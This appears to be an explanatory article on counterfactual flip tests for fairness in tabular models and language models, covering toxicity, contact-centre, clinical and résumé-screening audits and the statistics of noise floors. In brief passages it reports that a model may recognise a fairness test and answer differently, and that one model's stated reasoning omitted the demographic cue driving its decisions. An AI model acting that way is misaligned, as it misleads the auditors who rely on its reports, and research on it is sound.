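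Bian writes that if a model's discriminative risk is above zero, "there must be something discriminative" in it. Many people would agree about Rule 2 in the original example. The claim is true of the kidney equation only if "discriminative" means that the model distinguishes between the sexes, which is not necessarily unfair. Black and colleagues are more careful, writing that a person in a flipset, whose decision differs from their counterpart's, is not necessarily a victim of discrimination, because a "business necessity" may justify the difference.

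For example, in the Chicago data, they matched Black and white people who were all truly at high risk, according to the city's own scores. The model marked 102 Black people as low risk but their white counterparts as high risk. The high-risk white people were all quite young, so the matching paired some older Black people with younger white people. The model relied heavily on age, so the age difference alone could explain the different decisions. Whether the model should use age is a separate question from whether it favours one race.

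### Records that describe nobody

Like shuffling, a flip test can create records that could not belong to any real person. The training file of the Adult data set, which comes from 1994 census data, has 32,561 records, including 13,193 husbands and 1,568 wives. Flipping sex turns almost all of these people, about 45 percent of the file, into female husbands or male wives. Shuffling sex would create about 5,400 such records, or 17 percent. The FairPipes tests by Molinier and colleagues also altered marital status and family role one column at a time, which can produce husbands who have never married.

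These records can determine the score. Suppose one lender approves every husband and wife, and another approves every male husband and every female wife. The two lenders make the same decision on every consistent record. But the first has a flip rate of zero and the second has a flip rate of 45 percent, because the second refuses a female husband.

A model trained on the data could resemble either rule, since almost no training record distinguishes them. Its answer for a female husband is an extrapolation, a prediction for a kind of input it had little or no data on. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain how extrapolation distorts measures based on shuffling. In their example, a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy. If the tester shuffled the pregnancy column, they would evaluate the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

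They then simulated an outcome that depended on one input, x₁, plus a little noise. A second input, x₂, did not affect the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, so high values of one almost never occurred with low values of the other. They trained random forests on 200 such records. When they shuffled x₂, many of the new records combined a high x₁ with a low x₂. Each tree in a forest predicts the average outcome of the training records in the same branch. For these unusual combinations, some trees used training records with a similar x₁, and others used records with a similar x₂. The prediction therefore changed with x₂, and the forest seemed to rely on an input that did not matter.

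The predictions of 100 neural networks trained in the same way varied widely where there were no data. In a larger simulation with ten inputs, shuffling ranked two correlated inputs above three others that were just as important, for both forests and neural networks. The ranking was correct for a linear regression, because it extends the same straight line everywhere. So if sex correlates strongly with other inputs, shuffling may exaggerate how much a flexible model relies on sex in its predictions for real people.

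These flips still matter, because they are the model's actual answers and a combination that was impossible in 1994 may occur later. Same-sex marriage is now legal throughout the United States, so a bank still using a model trained on the old data might apply it to same-sex married couples, who were absent from that data. But a tester who wants to know how the bank treats its present customers should report the flips among spouses separately from the rest.

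### Can the test keep its records realistic?

A tester could leave out any pair that contains an impossible record. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, give an example where this works. A company pays a bonus to employees who have met their goals and are either female or not pregnant. Only women can be pregnant in their example, so the second condition is always true and the bonus depends only on the goals. But flipping the sex of a pregnant woman who has met her goals produces a pregnant man, who would not get the bonus. If the tester leaves out this pair, the false alarm disappears.

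The same filter can let obvious discrimination pass. If a lender approved every husband and refused every wife, flipping only their sex would never produce a possible record, leaving no pairs to compare. Cooper and Bousdira prove that a classifier can pass such a test even if its output always equals the protected attribute. They propose instead finding the simplest facts that guarantee each decision, and calling the decision unfair if every such explanation includes the attribute. When no rule links protected features to the others, this gives the same result as the filtered flip test. Otherwise it can catch cases that the filter misses, but it may be much harder to compute.

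Fisher and colleagues' conditional model reliance avoids most impossible records by shuffling an attribute only among similar people. If the tester shuffles sex only among people with the same family role, husbands stay male and wives stay female. The test then can't show whether sex affects the model's predictions for husbands and wives, who make up 45 percent of the people in the file.

In the regression version of this method, the tester shuffles only the errors in predicting the attribute. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can still produce values outside the range of the data. The paper proposes first replacing each value with its rank, rescaled to a bell curve, then shuffling the errors and converting the results back. This keeps the new values within the original range. The paper also proves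 that the new records have the same distribution as the real ones if the relationships between the inputs follow a pattern called a Gaussian copula. The rank-based version suits income better than sex, because everyone of the same sex has the same rank.

The new version still measures only the information that an input does not share with the others. The more closely sex is tied to family role, the less of it remains to shuffle, so the score can be low even if the model uses sex heavily.

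*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) warns that editing sensitive attributes can produce unrealistic tests and false positives. Some newer tools therefore edit related fields too. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) describes flipping the protected attribute and updating the fields that depend on it. A tester can write a rule by hand that changes "husband" to "wife" when the recorded sex changes, but most relationships between fields are less clear. For example, it is hard to say whether a woman's occupation or working hours should change when her record is edited to say she is a man.

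In *TabChange*, Dahal and Kacker (2026) first calculate the mutual information between the attribute and every other column, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If no value exceeds 0.1, they change only the attribute. In the Adult data, the value for sex and family role is 0.27, so they use neural networks instead. One network compresses each record into a code, and a second predicts the person's sex from that code. The first is trained to remove information about sex until the second can no longer predict it well. A third network then rebuilds the record from the code and the new sex.

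After this procedure, 99.8 percent of the Adult test records satisfied the rules that Dahal and Kacker had extracted from the data. But the records changed more than consistency seems to require. On their scale, changing only sex moves a record by 1.41, and changing both sex and family role moves it by 2. The edited records moved by 2.75 on average, so the method must often have changed other fields too. If the model's decision then changes, the tester cannot tell whether sex or another field caused it.

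Realism is also hard to define. In the German credit data, sex had only weak links with any other single column, so Dahal and Kacker flipped only that column. After the flip, 55 percent of the 200 test records broke at least one extracted rule. The data set has only 1,000 records, so some of these rules may be coincidences. A tester who enforced them could exclude unusual but real people, who may be the ones a model treats worst. Some tools generate realistic records but then flip the attribute, which leaves the second record in each pair no more plausible than before.

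*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) warns that changing a person's race but not their ZIP code may create someone who is statistically very unlikely to exist. It instead compares loan applicants with real members of the other group who have similar finances. The test then depends on which financial features the researchers match, and any other difference between matched people could explain a different decision.

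Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, measured how much the choice of comparison matters. They simulated data in which being a woman lowered an applicant's salary and account balance, and a bank that used only those two amounts to decide on loans, so a flip test would score it zero. For each woman, they compared the refusal rate among 15 similar women with the rate among 15 men. They found 55 possible cases of discrimination when they chose men whose finances resembled hers, and 288 when they chose men who resembled her causal counterfactual. One woman with a salary of 35,000 had a male counterfactual who earned 50,796.

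They found a similar increase on the law school data, using an invented admissions rule that considered only grades and test scores. The number of non-white applicants who appeared to face discrimination rose from 33 to 256, or from 0.9 to 7.3 percent.

In the 233 loan cases that appeared only with the counterfactual comparison, the bank refused 92 percent of the similar women, 99 percent of the men with similar finances, and 5 percent of the men who resembled the richer counterfactual. These cases are not evidence that the bank treated women worse than men with similar finances. They show unfairness by the bank only if it should have corrected for the lower salaries and balances that women had when they applied.

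## How is the attribute disturbed in text?

A loan form may have a field for sex, which a tester can edit without changing anything else. A letter asking for the same loan might reveal the writer's sex through a first name, a pronoun or a mention of a husband, or not reveal it at all. To run a flip test on text, the tester has to choose which cues to change, and her result depends on whether the model uses those cues.

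### Kinds of edit

Most of the examples below come from two studies. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tested models that flag toxic online comments. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested language models that grade how contact-centre agents handle customers' calls.

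| Edit | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Identity term | Some people are gay | Some people are straight |
| Pronoun | He also provided a refund | She also provided a refund |
| Name | John | Sathya |
| Explicit descriptor | (no mention of disability) | The agent uses a screen reader |
| Dialect or style | Have a great day! | God bless, have a great day! |

An identity term often describes someone the text mentions, while the other edits in the table describe the person the model is judging. The replacement for a pronoun depends on its grammatical role, so "her" becomes "his" in "her book" and "him" in "I saw her". In a conversation between an agent and a customer, the tester must change only the agent's pronouns. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used a language model to find the passages to change. They signalled ethnicity first by changing only the name, and then by also adding a few words,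 such as "Gracias" for a Hispanic agent or "yaar" for an Indian one.

A test that changes only a weak cue to an applicant's group can underestimate a model's bias. Suppose the bank gives written applications from the 100 loan applicants to a language model that follows Rule 3, so it approves medium-income applicants only if it infers that they belong to A. The model recognizes half of the names common in B and classifies everyone else as a member of A. If the tester swaps names between the groups, about 10 of the 20 medium-income members of A lose their loans and about 5 of the 10 in B gain one, a flip rate of 15 percent. If she instead adds a line stating each applicant's group and then changes it, all 30 medium-income decisions flip, a rate of 30 percent.

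### Early measures

Garg and colleagues found that a toxicity model gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 percent chance. Earlier research had traced this kind of error to the training data, where words such as "gay" appeared often in toxic comments. To measure the problem, they defined a gap for each text x:

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all edited versions x′

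Here f is the model's toxicity score, and each x′ is a copy of the text with one identity term replaced by another from a list of 50. The gap for a data set is the average gap over the texts that contain such a term. Garg and colleagues call this "counterfactual token fairness" and acknowledge that it is narrower than full counterfactual fairness.

A developer can reduce the gap to zero by replacing every identity term with the same placeholder. Like deleting the group column, this leaves proxies in place. It also fails for pairs such as "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where two words have to change together.

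In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) swapped names instead. They took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures. On average, the highest and lowest toxicity scores for the same comment differed by slightly more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding names to the list can widen this gap but never narrow it. Some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02.

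They also estimate that 10 to 40 percent of the comments a model labels toxic could change label when a name replaces the pronoun. This is not a flip rate over all comments. It is the Jaccard distance, which ignores comments that the model never flags:

distance = 1 − (comments flagged both times) / (comments flagged at least once)

Suppose a model flags 50 of 1,000 comments before a swap and 50 after it, with 40 comments flagged both times. The Jaccard distance between the two sets of flagged comments is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent, but only 20 of the 1,000 labels (2 percent) changed.

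### What testers record

An example from Prabhakaran and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the measure. Their toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90. When the name was replaced, the score was 0.80 for Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Flip rate, if the model flags scores of 0.75 or more | 4 of 6 pairs, or 67% |
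| Flip rate, if the model flags scores of 0.50 or more | 0% |
| Mean absolute difference in scores | 0.115 |
| Signed difference, man minus average of the women | 0.16 |

Only the signed difference shows the direction of the change in the model's output. But if Justin Timberlake is the only man in the comparison, a tester can't tell whether the change comes from his gender or from something else about him.

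Mayilvaghanan and colleagues use the first and third measures for language models, calling them "counterfactual flip rate" and "mean absolute score difference". They compare every pair of versions of each transcript, then average over all transcripts. With six ethnic groups there are 15 pairs. If a model reversed its verdict for one group on every transcript, the verdicts would differ in 5 of the 15 pairs, so the flip rate would be 33 percent. Galhotra and colleagues' rule for the causal discrimination score would make it 100 percent.

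Hiring tests often use a signed difference, which is one group's interview rate minus the other's. As with the mixed lending rule, this difference can be zero even if many decisions flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel.

When a model writes free text, there may be no decision or score to compare. The tester can instead measure each text's sentiment, or how positive its wording is, and compare the texts' embeddings to see how similar their meanings are. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) applies such comparisons to a hiring system that ranks résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement and then summarizes them. The paper tests whether demographic edits change the ranking and the summaries. Even a tiny change in similarity matters if it moves an applicant from tenth place to eleventh and the recruiter reads only ten résumés.

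Sentiment and similarity scores can each miss what matters to the applicant. Two summaries may be equally positive even if one leaves out her best qualification. A similarity score may be lower because of the omission, but it doesn't show whether the omission hurts her.

### The contact-centre audit

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested 18 language models from 2024 and 2025 on 3,000 real transcripts from 12 industries. Some of the 18 were the same model with different settings. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had acknowledged the customer's concern, and wrote coaching notes. The table shows how often an edit reversed an answer, averaged over the models.

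| What changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Gender: name and pronouns | 6.8% |
| Ethnicity: name only | 6.0% |
| Ethnicity: name and added words | 9.7% |
| Religion: name only | 6.3% |
| Religion: name and added words | 9.2% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Record of past performance | 9.0% |
| Description of the customer | 9.6% |
| Earlier coaching notes | 16.4% |

Some of these flips come from random variation between runs, so the rates overstate the effect of the edits. Comparisons between rows are still informative. Earlier coaching notes, which contain no information about the call being graded, reversed more than twice as many answers as changing the name did.

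Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found higher rates when words were added, and they conclude that models remain biased when the cues are implicit. That is plausible, but the added words could also change answers for other reasons. For example, a grader might consider "God bless" unprofessional from an agent of any religion. A tester could separate the two explanations by giving the same phrase to agents with Christian and Muslim names.

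Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest average flip rate, at 5.4 percent, and the small Llama 3.2 3B had the highest, at 13.0 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet may have had an advantage, because the researchers also used it to check whether each edit preserved the transcript's meaning. It rejected about 20 percent of the ethnicity and religion edits. The researchers retried rejected edits and kept only the versions it accepted, so the test may have left out edits to which this model was especially sensitive. Human reviewers agreed that at least 98 percent of the accepted versions preserved the meaning, but that doesn't remove the possible advantage.

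Telling models to be fair reduced the flip rate by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points in seven of the eight models that were told this. The study comes from Observe.AI, which sells software for contact centres. Outsiders can't repeat the main test because the transcripts are private. The study's two measures also ignore direction, so the rates in the table don't show which groups the models favoured.

### Emergency patients

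Omar and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency cases. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical details, 31 with a sociodemographic label and one without. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where most of the work took place. That is about six recommendations per model for each version of a case. The total makes the study look larger than it is, because all the recommendations concern the same 1,000 cases.

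The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labelled as high-income, and more often advised no further testing for those labelled as low-income. A later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, adds that the models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. It reports a six- to sevenfold difference in how often the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups. The patterns appeared in all nine models, and the review finds no support for them in clinical guidelines.

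Extra care can harm patients. An unnecessary invasive procedure can cause injury, and a psychiatric referral can delay treatment for a physical illness. A signed difference shows which group gets more care, but a doctor still has to judge whether the patient needed it. The income result is easier to interpret because income alone doesn't make a scan more useful.

Some labels may be medically relevant. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer if the patient would have nowhere to recover. A tester therefore needs to examine each label and recommendation together, because a single flip rate for all 31 labels would mix justified changes with unjustified ones.

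### Résumé screening

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied how the rest of the prompt affects the result. In one test, they varied the names on 111 real information technology résumés to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With simple prompts like those in earlier studies, the interview rates of Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models.

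The gaps grew when the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture. With details about Meta, one model, Mistral Small 24B, went from a gap of 2 points to one of 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but gaps returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. (The researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this last test, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

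Wherever a bias emerged, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused this, but removing it made little difference. The instruction not to discriminate might still have contributed, since it was present throughout.

Karvonen and Marks conclude that simple tests can miss biases that appear in realistic use. The results support this, but part of the change may come from how many decisions were close. In the loan example, only the decisions for the 30 medium-income applicants can flip. Similarly, a model that accepts or rejects nearly every résumé can show only a small gap. If the added details made more candidates borderline, the same underlying preference would produce a larger gap.

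The models' explanations did not reveal that the demographic cue had affected their decisions. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the cue changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added one line about membership in a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory, in the same two cities, signalled a white one. The open models tended to favour candidates from the Black colleges, so deleting names from applications would not have prevented the bias.

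### What else does the edit change?

A college also suggests prestige, region and field of study, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. Morehouse is a men's college, so replacing Emory with Morehouse also signals the candidate's likely sex.

To check whether race explained the college result, the researchers compared each model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for prompts about Black and white people. They then adjusted the activations during résumé screening to remove this difference, along with a similar one for gender. The adjustment greatly reduced the college gap, even though they had derived it from different prompts. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the models treated the colleges partly as racial cues. Names can also suggest social class, so the adjustment may have removed some of that information too.

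Names create the same problem in simpler tests. Mildred sounds older than Madison, and some names suggest wealthy parents or a recent immigrant. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues illustrate their gender edit by changing Michael to Priya, which also changes the agent's apparent ethnicity. If all their gender edits were like this, nobody could tell how much of the 6.8 percent flip rate came from gender. A tester can reduce the problem by using many names from each group and matching the names on the age and class they suggest. She can also swap names within a group, such as Michael for David, to see how much a name matters when gender and ethnicity stay the same.

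Changing an identity term can change what a sentence means. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so a good toxicity model should score them differently. Prabhakaran and colleagues make the same point about comparing someone to Hitler or to Gandhi. Forcing a model to treat such pairs alike could leave the more vulnerable group less protected.

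Garg and colleagues therefore focus on comments that human raters consider non-toxic. A harmless comment about one group usually remains harmless when it mentions another, whereas an insult may depend on a stereotype about one group. This filter helps, but if raters wrongly label harmless comments about gay people as toxic, the main analysis leaves out some of the comments where the model is most likely to repeat their mistake.

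An explicit label can affect a model differently from a name. Doctors don't usually open a case summary by calling the patient "high-income", so the label may lead a model to give income more weight. Or the model may recognize a fairness test and answer more cautiously than it would if a name or an address suggested the patient's income. Explicit labels can therefore exaggerate or hide a bias. A hospital that wants to know how a model will treat its patients should test the cues that appear in its own records.

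In some tasks, the right answer depends on the attribute. *BeliefSim* (Borah, Khan et al., 2026) asked language models to predict whether a particular person would believe a news claim. Age and education can be related to which claims people believe, so a model that changes its prediction for an older person may be using real information. Borah and colleagues warn that such changes do not always mean stereotyping.

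To separate the two, they selected claims that the compared groups had judged true or false at the same rates. Knowing a person's group could not improve a prediction about these claims, so flips were more likely to reflect stereotypes. Llama and DeepSeek models changed their predictions much more often than Mistral and Qwen models, and the most flips came from changing a person's education or whether they lived in a city. In another test, the researchers withheld 70 percent of the survey answers describing people's beliefs. Adding demographic details then made Qwen more accurate for every attribute but made several other models less accurate for some attributes.

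Borah and colleagues add that a low flip rate doesn't guarantee fairness either, since the beliefs in the prompt can act as proxies.

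## How much of a language model's flip rate is noise?

A language model may approve a loan application and then refuse the same application a minute later, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Rewording the application without changing its meaning may also change the answer. A flip test on text counts these changes together with any that the sensitive attribute causes. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of language models on medical questions, adding a demographic description to a case changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3 percent. To interpret that figure, a reader needs to know how many answers would have changed on a rerun or after a neutral edit.

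### Running the same case again

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a clinical agent changes its decisions when its input stays the same. The agent is a language model that handles a patient's case in steps. It judges how urgent the case is, orders tests, reads the results, decides on admission and intensive care, prescribes painkillers and writes up the case. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 16 invented cases, keeping the patient description identical, and recorded six yes-or-no actions.

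Ten runs give 45 pairs to compare, so the 16 cases and six actions gave 4,320 comparisons. The two runs disagreed in 374 of them, an instability floor of 8.7 percent. The floor was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled substances. The model had no criteria for the decision about controlled substances, so it may have interpreted the question differently from run to run. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action.

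The researchers' software identified the model behind these figures as Claude Haiku 4.5. Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, had the lowest and highest floors, so a tester can't infer a model's floor from its size or from another model's floor.

A model's totals can stay the same across repeated runs even if many of its individual answers change. For example, it could recommend a scan for 50 of 100 patients every time but choose a different 50 on each run. Omar and colleagues, who tested language models on emergency cases, reran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions, but this doesn't imply that the flip rate from noise is low.

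Taking a majority vote over five runs lowered the main model's floor from 8.7 to 5.3 percent, a reduction of 39 percent (95 percent confidence interval 18 to 64). Voting does not make an evenly split decision more consistent, because if a model approves an application half the time, the majority of five runs also approves it half the time.

Testers can also set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero, so that it always picks the most probable word. This eliminated disagreement in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and left a disagreement rate of 2.7 percent in the fourth. A model on a commercial server still had a rate of 2.3 percent, compared with about 10 percent at a temperature of 1. Servers process many users' requests together, and the mix can affect tiny rounding errors in the model's calculations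 enough to change a close decision.

Both remedies change the system under test. Suppose a lender runs its model at a temperature above zero, where the model has a 51 percent chance of approving an application from group A and a 49 percent chance of approving the same application from group B. At temperature zero, it would always approve the first and refuse the second. The lender should test the model at the temperature it uses, where switching the group changes the chance of approval by only 2 percentage points.

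### How little a real effect adds

Suppose a model approves an application with probability p if it names group A and probability q if it names group B, and that each run is independent. The two decisions differ if the model approves only the A version or only the B version:

expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two runs of the A version differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the B version with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these two floors is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (p − q)². Therefore

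expected flip rate = average floor of the two versions + (p − q)²

If the approval probabilities are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, the floors are 0.48 and 0.50, with an average of 0.49. The label's effect is 0.1, which squares to 0.01, so the expected flip rate is 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50. Group B's chance of a loan is 10 percentage points lower, but the flip rate is only 1 percentage point above the average floor.

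A tester who measured the floor only on the B version would get 0.50 and find no excess. The flip rate can also be lower than the floor of one version. If the two versions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the expected flip rate is 0.46, while the floor for the first version is 0.48.

Suppose a language model judging the 100 loan applicants approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone with a low one. It approves medium-income applicants 60 percent of the time if the application says A and 50 percent of the time if it says B. On average, a flip test would change 15 of the 100 decisions, and rerunning the same applications would change 14.7. The two rates are almost equal even though the model favors A, so a flip rate close to the rerun rate is not evidence of fairness.

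### Counting the flips in each direction

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend the exact McNemar test, a signed paired test, for detecting an overall effect. The tester runs each application once as A and once as B, and keeps only the pairs in which the model approved one version but not the other. If the label makes no difference, each of these pairs is equally likely to favour A or B, no matter how unstable the model is. The tester calculates how often fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

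With approval probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the model approves only the A version in 30 percent of pairs (0.6 × 0.5) and only the B version in 20 percent (0.5 × 0.4). Among 1,000 medium-income applicants, about 300 flips would favour A and 200 would favour B. Chance would produce such an uneven split only about once in 100,000 tests. But the total of 500 flips would be just 10 above the floor, well within random variation. The example's 30 medium-income applicants are too few even for the signed test, because chance often produces a split such as 9 to 6.

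In simulations based on the main model's instability, Bellibatlu and colleagues raised the probability of an action by up to 10 points in every case. The signed test detected the increase in 15 percent of simulations with 50 cases, 44 percent with 100 and 94 percent with 300. When they raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test detected an effect in only 5 percent of simulations, even with 300 cases. To find effects that cancel like this, a tester must run each case many times under both labels.

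### Reruns in an audit of pain treatment

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) compared flip rates with reruns for 17 models, some in several configurations. They used six cases of their own and 50 from *Q-Pain* (2021), a set of descriptions of patients in pain whose race and sex a tester can vary. The models rated each patient's pain and decided whether to offer an opioid.

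Changing the patient's identity typically changed an answer only about 0.5 percentage points more often than rerunning the same prompt did. After correcting for the number of tests across the whole study, none of the 1,386 comparisons between White men and other groups was significant. Six were significant when the correction was applied within each model instead, and all six showed higher pain ratings or more opioid offers for Black patients.

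Their results also show how comparing a flip rate with a floor can mislead. Testers often give a model the same seed, a number that determines its random choices, before and after an edit. This removes some of the random variation from the flip rate, but the floor still includes it because a floor has to come from runs with different seeds. For one model, Ministral 3 14B, stating a different race or sex changed 7.6 percent of strong-opioid decisions when the seed stayed the same, well below the floor of 17.1 percent. With different seeds, as in the floor, the flip rate was 18.8 percent, slightly above the floor.

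A nonsignificant difference may mean that there is no bias or that the test was too small to find it, so Young and Matthews also ran equivalence tests. The tester chooses the largest difference she would consider unimportant, then checks whether the confidence interval lies entirely within that margin. On the Q-Pain cases, every difference in pain ratings was within half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, which is good evidence that these models rated the groups alike. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because the data from a smaller experiment with four models and six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

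### Reacting to any rewording

Even without randomness, a model may react to the wording of an edit instead of its meaning. Changing "male" to "female" changes both the patient's sex and the words the model processes. The choice of name can also affect the result. In Young and Matthews's study, Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than every other group's, but most of the difference came from one of the two names for White men, Greg Baker. Patients named Todd Walsh got ratings similar to everyone else's.

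In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) propose comparing each attribute edit with a paraphrase. They tested two DeepSeek models on 919 medical exam questions, after removing those where the patient's sex was clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's sex changed 14.9 percent of the smaller model's answers, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The larger model changed fewer answers, 7.4 percent for the swap and 6.0 percent for the paraphrase, but the difference between the swap and the paraphrase was significant (p = 0.038).

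They construct the baseline in three steps:

1. Calculate what share of the text's tokens (words or parts of words) the attribute edit changes.
2. Ask another language model to paraphrase the original while changing about the same share. It gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point.
3. Run the model under test on the original, the attribute edit and the paraphrase, and measure how far each of the two edits moves its answers.

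Paraphrases that change more of the text cause more flips. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed tokens from 5 to 60 percent, the flip rate for one medical question rose from 6 to 14 percent. A tester who compared a one-word gender edit with a complete rewrite would therefore underestimate the gender effect.

To test whether the attribute edit causes more flips than the paraphrase, they use a bootstrap. They draw cases at random from the data, allowing repeats, until they have as many as in the original set, then subtract the paraphrase's flip rate from the attribute edit's. They repeat this at least 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the attribute edit did not cause more flips. They keep each case's attribute edit and paraphrase together, so a borderline case affects both rates.

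If the model reveals the probability of each possible answer, a tester can measure changes too small to cause a flip. Yang and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k)), summed over all answers k

P(k) is the probability of answer k before the edit, Q(k) is its probability afterwards, and M(k) is their average. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if the two versions share no possible answers. A paired t-test then checks whether the attribute edit causes a larger average divergence than the paraphrase.

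### Earlier findings against the new baseline

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models were more sensitive than human annotators to a patient's gender and style of writing. Their 36 annotators were medical students. Yang and colleagues reran part of the study on 100 cases with two Llama models. They swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "maybe", or added colourful language such as "really". These four changes, three treatment questions, five measures and two models made 120 tests.

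Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for colourful language in the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect. The measured effect of colourful language may be slightly inflated, because many of its paraphrases changed less text than intended. The gender paraphrases were much better matched, with 98 percent inside the permitted margin.

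This reanalysis weakens the claim that the models respond specifically to gender, but 100 cases are too few to rule out a small effect. It also does not show how the models compare with people, because nobody tested the medical students on the paraphrases.

Comparing the edits only with reruns would have made more of their effects look significant. The four edits, three questions and two models make 24 combinations. In 14 of these, the edit changed the answers significantly more than reruns did, including on two questions when the patient's gender was swapped for the larger model. In only 2 of the 14 was the change also significant when compared with paraphrases. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop may come from differences between the statistical tests.

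Yang and colleagues also repeated the original Q-Pain experiment on GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. Of 28 comparisons between groups, 5 showed a significant difference in the probability of denying pain treatment. In 3 of these, the model was more likely to deny it to Asian men. For 4 of the 5, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect, which they say casts doubt on whether race was responsible.

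The test does not support a conclusion that strong. If paraphrasing raised the denial rate by 5 points for every group, it would not explain why the rate was about 3 points higher for Asian men than for Hispanic men. The researchers also compared race edits directly with paraphrases in GPT-2 and two newer models, and found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients. But all these race edits changed the patient from White to Black or Asian, so the estimates seem to include any average effect of the paraphrases. When the researchers replaced GPT-2's paraphrases with a fixed, irrelevant sentence, both race estimates moved by the same amount, and the disadvantage for Asian men became significant.

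The same approach found a clear gender effect in occupation classification. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies from the Bias in Bios data and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They changed half of the biographies from male to female and half from female to male, then fitted the equation

score after gender edit − score after paraphrase = β × direction + error

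The score is the log-odds of "professor", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse". The direction is 1 for a change to female and −1 for a change to male. Because the edits go both ways, any average effect of paraphrasing cancels out. The estimate of β was about −0.5 for both models and highly significant. If a model gave both answers equal probability, a change to female would lower the probability of "professor" from 50 to about 38 percent.

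The models usually favored one answer strongly, so the gender edits caused only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more flips than the paraphrases. With 4,472 biographies, even this small difference was significant. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's flip rate did not show a significant effect (p = 0.093), but the probability-based measures did.

In simulations with effects of known size, Yang and colleagues found that measures based on the model's answer probabilities reliably detected moderate effects on one medical question. Flip rates detected them little more often than the 5 percent expected from false alarms. Some providers, including Claude's, do not release these probabilities. A tester can instead run each version of the question many times and estimate them from the decisions.

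### Is a paraphrase the right baseline?

Paraphrasing shows how much a model reacts to ordinary rewording, but it may also change the meaning. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a patient's "somewhat intense" ache becomes "fairly intense", which could reasonably make a doctor more concerned. They acknowledge that such changes can inflate the baseline and hide a real effect of the attribute.

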